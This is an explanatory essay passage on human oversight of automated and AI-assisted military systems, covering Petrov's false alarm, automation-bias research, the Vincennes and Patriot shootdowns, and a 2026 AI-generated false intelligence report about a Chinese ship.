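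How much harm the mistake would have done depends on Soviet launch policy. If Soviet forces were going to wait for explosions before launching, Petrov's report would have delayed their preparations, at most until radar detected the missiles. If they depended on launching before the warheads landed, they might have lost many of the missiles in their silos. A policy of waiting therefore made it fairly safe for Petrov to doubt the alarm, but it also makes it less likely that he prevented a war.

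An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks would have a reason to begin with one. Suppose this raises the share of real attacks that start with about five missiles from 1% to 50%. Such a start is then just as common in real attacks as in false alarms, so the officer can't use the number of missiles to tell them apart. The odds of a real attack stay at 0.03 instead of falling to a fiftieth of that. Any fixed rule that an enemy can discover has this problem, whether it's in a program or an officer's training manual. A person who weighs several things at once is harder to predict, but that also makes it harder for their own side to rely on them.

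### If another officer had been on duty

Kania thinks that an officer in Petrov's place who simply trusted the system might well have reported an American strike, and that the outcome could have been "worldwide thermonuclear war".

The first part is plausible. Petrov knew the system's software, and he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders. If the result depended so much on who was on duty, the mere presence of a person does not explain it. Kania concludes that having a human only notionally in the loop is not enough, and that operators need to understand how their algorithms work and where they are likely to fail.

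But the step from a trusting officer to a nuclear war depends on the assumption about Soviet launch policy that Podvig rejects. Petrov may also have been less exceptional than the story suggests. He can't have been on duty for every false alarm that reached the General Staff. Other officers, at Serpukhov-15 or further up, must have dealt with the rest, and no war followed. Most of those alarms were probably less serious than his, so this doesn't prove that a colleague would have made the same decision.

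A third kind of officer, one who called every alarm false without looking at the screen, would also have been right that night. His record would have been perfect for the whole Cold War because no real attack came, but he would have been useless in a real attack, the one situation the system existed for. A single correct answer therefore can't establish that Petrov judged well. His reasons are better evidence, but we know them almost entirely from interviews he gave years later.

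### Which loops should keep a person?

Even if the popular story were entirely true, it would be one case, and people tell it because Petrov was right. An officer who confirmed a false alarm that a superior then caught would be unlikely to become famous. Anyone who recommends keeping people in such loops also needs to know how often people catch a machine's errors and how often they add their own.

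The recommendation also has to specify which loop. Keating writes that the belief in leaving such decisions to people, despite their flaws, motivated Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The White House announced the statement after the two met in Peru.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might want such a rule because each country may be safer if the other's weapons wait for a person, even one it distrusts. A fully automatic system might pursue military goals without compassion. They say the main weakness of any such agreement is that inspectors can count missiles but have no accepted way to verify how an AI system will behave.

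Keating still cited the statement in October 2026 as the policy that expresses this belief. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It provides for no inspections and doesn't define "control". Biden left office two months after making it, so its force now depends on Xi and Biden's successor.

Petrov's case also supports the statement less directly than it seems to. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Petrov worked on the warning that comes before it. A government could replace every officer in a centre like Serpukhov-15 with software, leave the launch order to its president, and still comply with the statement. That president would be in much the same position as the commanders in Keating's example, who had full authority over boarding the Chinese ship but a false report of its cargo. The Pentagon's 2022 promise of a human in the loop also covers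 informing the president, so it comes much closer to protecting the job Petrov did.

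## Do people in the loop stop machine errors?

In 1983, the year of Petrov's alarm, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, which gave several reasons to expect that people would often miss a machine's mistakes. She wrote mainly about chemical works and similar plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches, ready to take over.

### The job that automation leaves

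Designers who consider people slow and unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. Bainbridge believed that designers gave little thought to helping operators do these tasks.

Taking over by hand is one of these leftover tasks. Manual skill fades without practice, especially the sense of how much to correct and when. An operator who has only watched for months may therefore overcorrect or react too late and make the process oscillate, as a pilot can with an aircraft. Operators also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

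The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm gets no such preparation.

Air France Flight 447 is an example of both problems. In June 2009 its airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, one of them kept pulling back on the stick, and nobody has explained why. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing 228 people.

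An operator who only has to call for help must still notice when something is wrong, and experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even highly motivated people can't watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

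A control computer can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, the computer opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays normal. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall.

Bainbridge's most serious objection was to having operators check the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate for the job.

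Her remedies depended on the time available. When a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the damage would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. To prepare for slower failures, operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

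Petrov had one advantage over the operators Bainbridge described. Oko worked badly, so its false alarms gave the officers regular practice in doubting it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to this tradition, objects that researchers treat variability in human performance as a problem to eliminate or control. It argues that few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Petrov's judgement fits that view well, but people can also reject what a machine shows them when the machine is right.

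### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and records what it detects. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

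| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet, climbing | The captain planned to fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that it might be an airliner |
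| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Operators began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | The captain had turned the firing key, and the missiles left the ship |

Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's height, course and speed. It also recorded the same transponder code throughout, on a channel that civilian aircraft use, and it recorded no military code.

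The F-14 report probably came from a mistake at one console. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen, but the equipment for reading its identification code was still set to an area near the airfield. The setting had to be changed by hand, and nobody changed it for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the supervisor took it for the airliner's. This was partly a design fault, since most users would expect the setting to follow the aircraft they had selected.

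Nobody has fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty's team suggested that one operator misread a distance as an altitude, or that he was already sure he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the readings to fit. The captain's air-warfare adviser repeated the reports without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain's large screens could not show altitude.

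The captain, Will Rogers, had the power of consent, because the missiles would not launch until he turned the key. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. During that time his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its guns had jammed. He did use some judgement when the aircraft was 20 miles away, waiting against his adviser's recommendation because it was not sending out the radar signals he expected from a fighter.

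The admiral commanding the task force had also agreed to the shot, provided the crew of the *Vincennes* warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check what they told him. A second approval adds very little protection when it is based on the first person's account.

Another ship, USS *Sides*, had its own radar data. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was a civilian flight, and its captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it would pass well clear of his ship. The *Vincennes* fired about a minute later.

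The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings.

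Crowe's argument also suggests that taking Rogers out of the loop wouldn't have saved the flight. Aegis measured the aircraft's movements accurately but couldn't identify its type. A program set to fire at any "assumed enemy" that ignored warnings and came within 10 miles would have fired too. Adding a check for a descent would have made the program wait, but somebody would have had to think of that rule in advance.

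Crowe himself had repeated some of the errors in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his first account, that the aircraft was diving outside its usual corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing within that corridor. One crewman recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet from around the time the missiles hit. Investigators found that Aegis had shown this figure 33 seconds after the first hit, as the wreckage fell. Without the tapes, the crew's memories might well have become the accepted account.

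### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit allied aircraft.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. Breaking Defense writes that Patriots were in automatic mode, firing unless somebody overrode them, so the battery's crew would have had only a veto. In the 2004 report by Britain's Ministry of Defence, the crew's role seems closer to giving consent. The computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, no identification signal came back, and the crew, with about a minute to decide, launched in self-defence. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft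 as it turned.

The army then tried to give people more control. It left the firing computers in automatic mode so that they would keep tracking targets, but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until a person switched it to "ready", which was meant to let that person decide whether it fired.

On 2 April, a faulty track appeared to show an incoming Scud missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning the crews should prepare to fire. The launchers reconnected to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and immediately triggered a launch. The missile killed Nathan White, a U.S. Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. The officer had unknowingly consented to the shot, and the crews had too little time to veto it.

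John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have a switch that stops it, but they don't know when to use it. Hawley rejected the idea that more automation means operators need less expertise. To intervene well, they need to know how the system reaches its decisions and where it is likely to be wrong.

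Patriot's crews lacked that knowledge. Hawley traced much of the software to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile and one missed missile could destroy a city. Over Iraq, most of the aircraft were friendly and the Scuds carried no nuclear warheads. In the car-brake formula, *p* and *M* had both fallen and *F* had risen, but neither the crews nor their commanders understood that the software was still biased towards firing.

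### Experiments with automated aids

The disasters don't show how the same people would have done without the machine. Experiments can, though usually with students and much lower stakes.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested what happens when an automatic aid stops working. Their volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some worked alone, some received advice from a computer, some approved its choice or could veto it, and some watched it do everything. When the computer failed, people who had used the most automation took longer to make their next decision. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Keeping people partly involved in the decisions reduced the problem.

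Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested people for automation bias. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Half had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, while the gauges were always accurate.

The students using the computer also had accurate gauges in front of them the whole time. When the computer did not flag a problem, they responded about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended something the gauges contradicted, they followed it in about 65% of cases.

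Experience doesn't remove the problem. In a related simulator study of 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed the engine working normally. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared, much as the *Vincennes* crew remembered a descent. But Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance.

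In a larger study using a military task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. An introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained officers might behave differently.

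### When checking makes the results worse

The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), who combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference was small but reliable, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks such as writing.

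When people outperformed the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and a person reviews each answer. Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that the person wrongly changes. The share of wrong answers after the review is

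*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Say the person catches half of the errors and spoils 3% of the right answers.

| Machine's error rate | Errors left uncorrected | Errors the person adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| 2% | 1% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The same reviewer cuts the poor machine's errors by more than a third but nearly doubles the good machine's errors. With these numbers, the review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time.

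The meta-analysis doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. In the table, replacing the poor machine with the good one cuts the final error rate from 12.4% to 3.9%, although the good machine would do better still without the reviewer. Better models could lead to worse outcomes if people trusted them so much that they stopped catching errors, but the comparison with the AI alone doesn't measure this.

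Counting all errors equally is also wrong for weapons. A reviewer who blocks a few justified shots may be worth having if each wrong shot could start a war. Most of the experiments also measured average performance on ordinary tasks, while early warning depends on performance in rare events. A reviewer's value still depends on both *c* and *w*, but people who call for a human in the loop usually mention only *c*.

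### The false report about a Chinese ship

The American intelligence report that mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear weapons parts went out in spring 2026. Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen of CNN revealed the mistake on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing four anonymous sources. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

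*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. The report's familiar format seems to have made the claim look as if it had been checked in the usual way.

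Officials found the error only when they looked more closely at the evidence, just before the planned boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible in the analyst's case, although nobody has published the exact questions or answers. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

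No machine could have boarded the ship. The commanders could approve the operation, and they nearly did. But people also stopped it, so the case is partly a success for human oversight. They had time because sending aircraft and a boarding party takes far longer than turning a key. If the same report had reached a crew with a minute to decide, probably no one would have gone back to the original intelligence.

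### What a person needs to catch an error

The most obvious requirement is enough time between when a person learns of the problem and the last moment they can stop it. The second Patriot shootdown left almost none. But extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check, and the Chinese ship report circulated among many people before anyone checked it.

People in the loop also need a source of information that doesn't depend on the machine's conclusion. The officers who dismissed the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 could ask the radar and satellite stations directly. The commanders who read about the Chinese ship had only the analyst's report, and the admiral who approved the *Vincennes* shot had only the ship's account. The source also has to be easy to use. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that a captain could check without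 taking his attention off the rest of the battle.

Training has to cover how the machine fails, as well as how to operate it. Patriot's crews needed to know that its software was biased towards firing, and the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" needed to know what that order would do. Training also has to include practice with cases where the machine is wrong. Bainbridge warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so operators have to learn general ways of finding the cause, such as comparing two instruments.

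Authority to disagree must include the power to prompt a check, as well as permission to speak. The officer on the *Vincennes* who suspected an airliner jumped up and said so. Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but the countdown to the shot continued. If a rule had required someone to read out the altitude from the computer after such a warning, the check would have taken a few seconds and exposed the mistake. Crowe similarly recommended that senior officers confirm important reports before passing them on.

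These conditions are a reasonable inference from a handful of cases and some experiments, not a tested formula. Some can also conflict. A crew that consults a second source takes longer to respond, and in a real attack people may die because of the delay.

### Why remembered successes mislead

Petrov's fame suggests that people remember the officers who were right. Suppose officers face 100 serious false alarms. They dismiss 60 and pass on 40, and other people catch all 40 in time. If journalists later write about only the three most dramatic dismissals, readers will see officers succeed three times out of three, although the true rate was 60%.

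The worst failures are missing for a different reason, which is that few people would be left to study a false alarm that had led to nuclear war. Every history of these alarms therefore comes from a world in which none of them led to one. If there were ten serious alarms and each had a 5% chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all ten would still be about 60%. At 1% each, it would be about 90%. Survival is somewhat better evidence for the lower risk, but it can't rule out the higher one.

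In air defence the bias can run the other way, because a shootdown leaves wreckage and an inquiry, while a correct decision not to fire leaves almost no record. In one week of July 1988, Oman's air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights, and naval crews in the Gulf let such flights pass every day. Most of those decisions were probably easy, so they don't excuse the *Vincennes*, but we can't calculate an error rate from the disasters alone.

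Better estimates would need records of every serious alarm, including whether the operator agreed with the machine and whether each was right. Outsiders mostly learn of military AI errors through leaks. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate without restrictions, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter cited the Chinese ship and the strike on Minab in Iran, where an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated geographical data.
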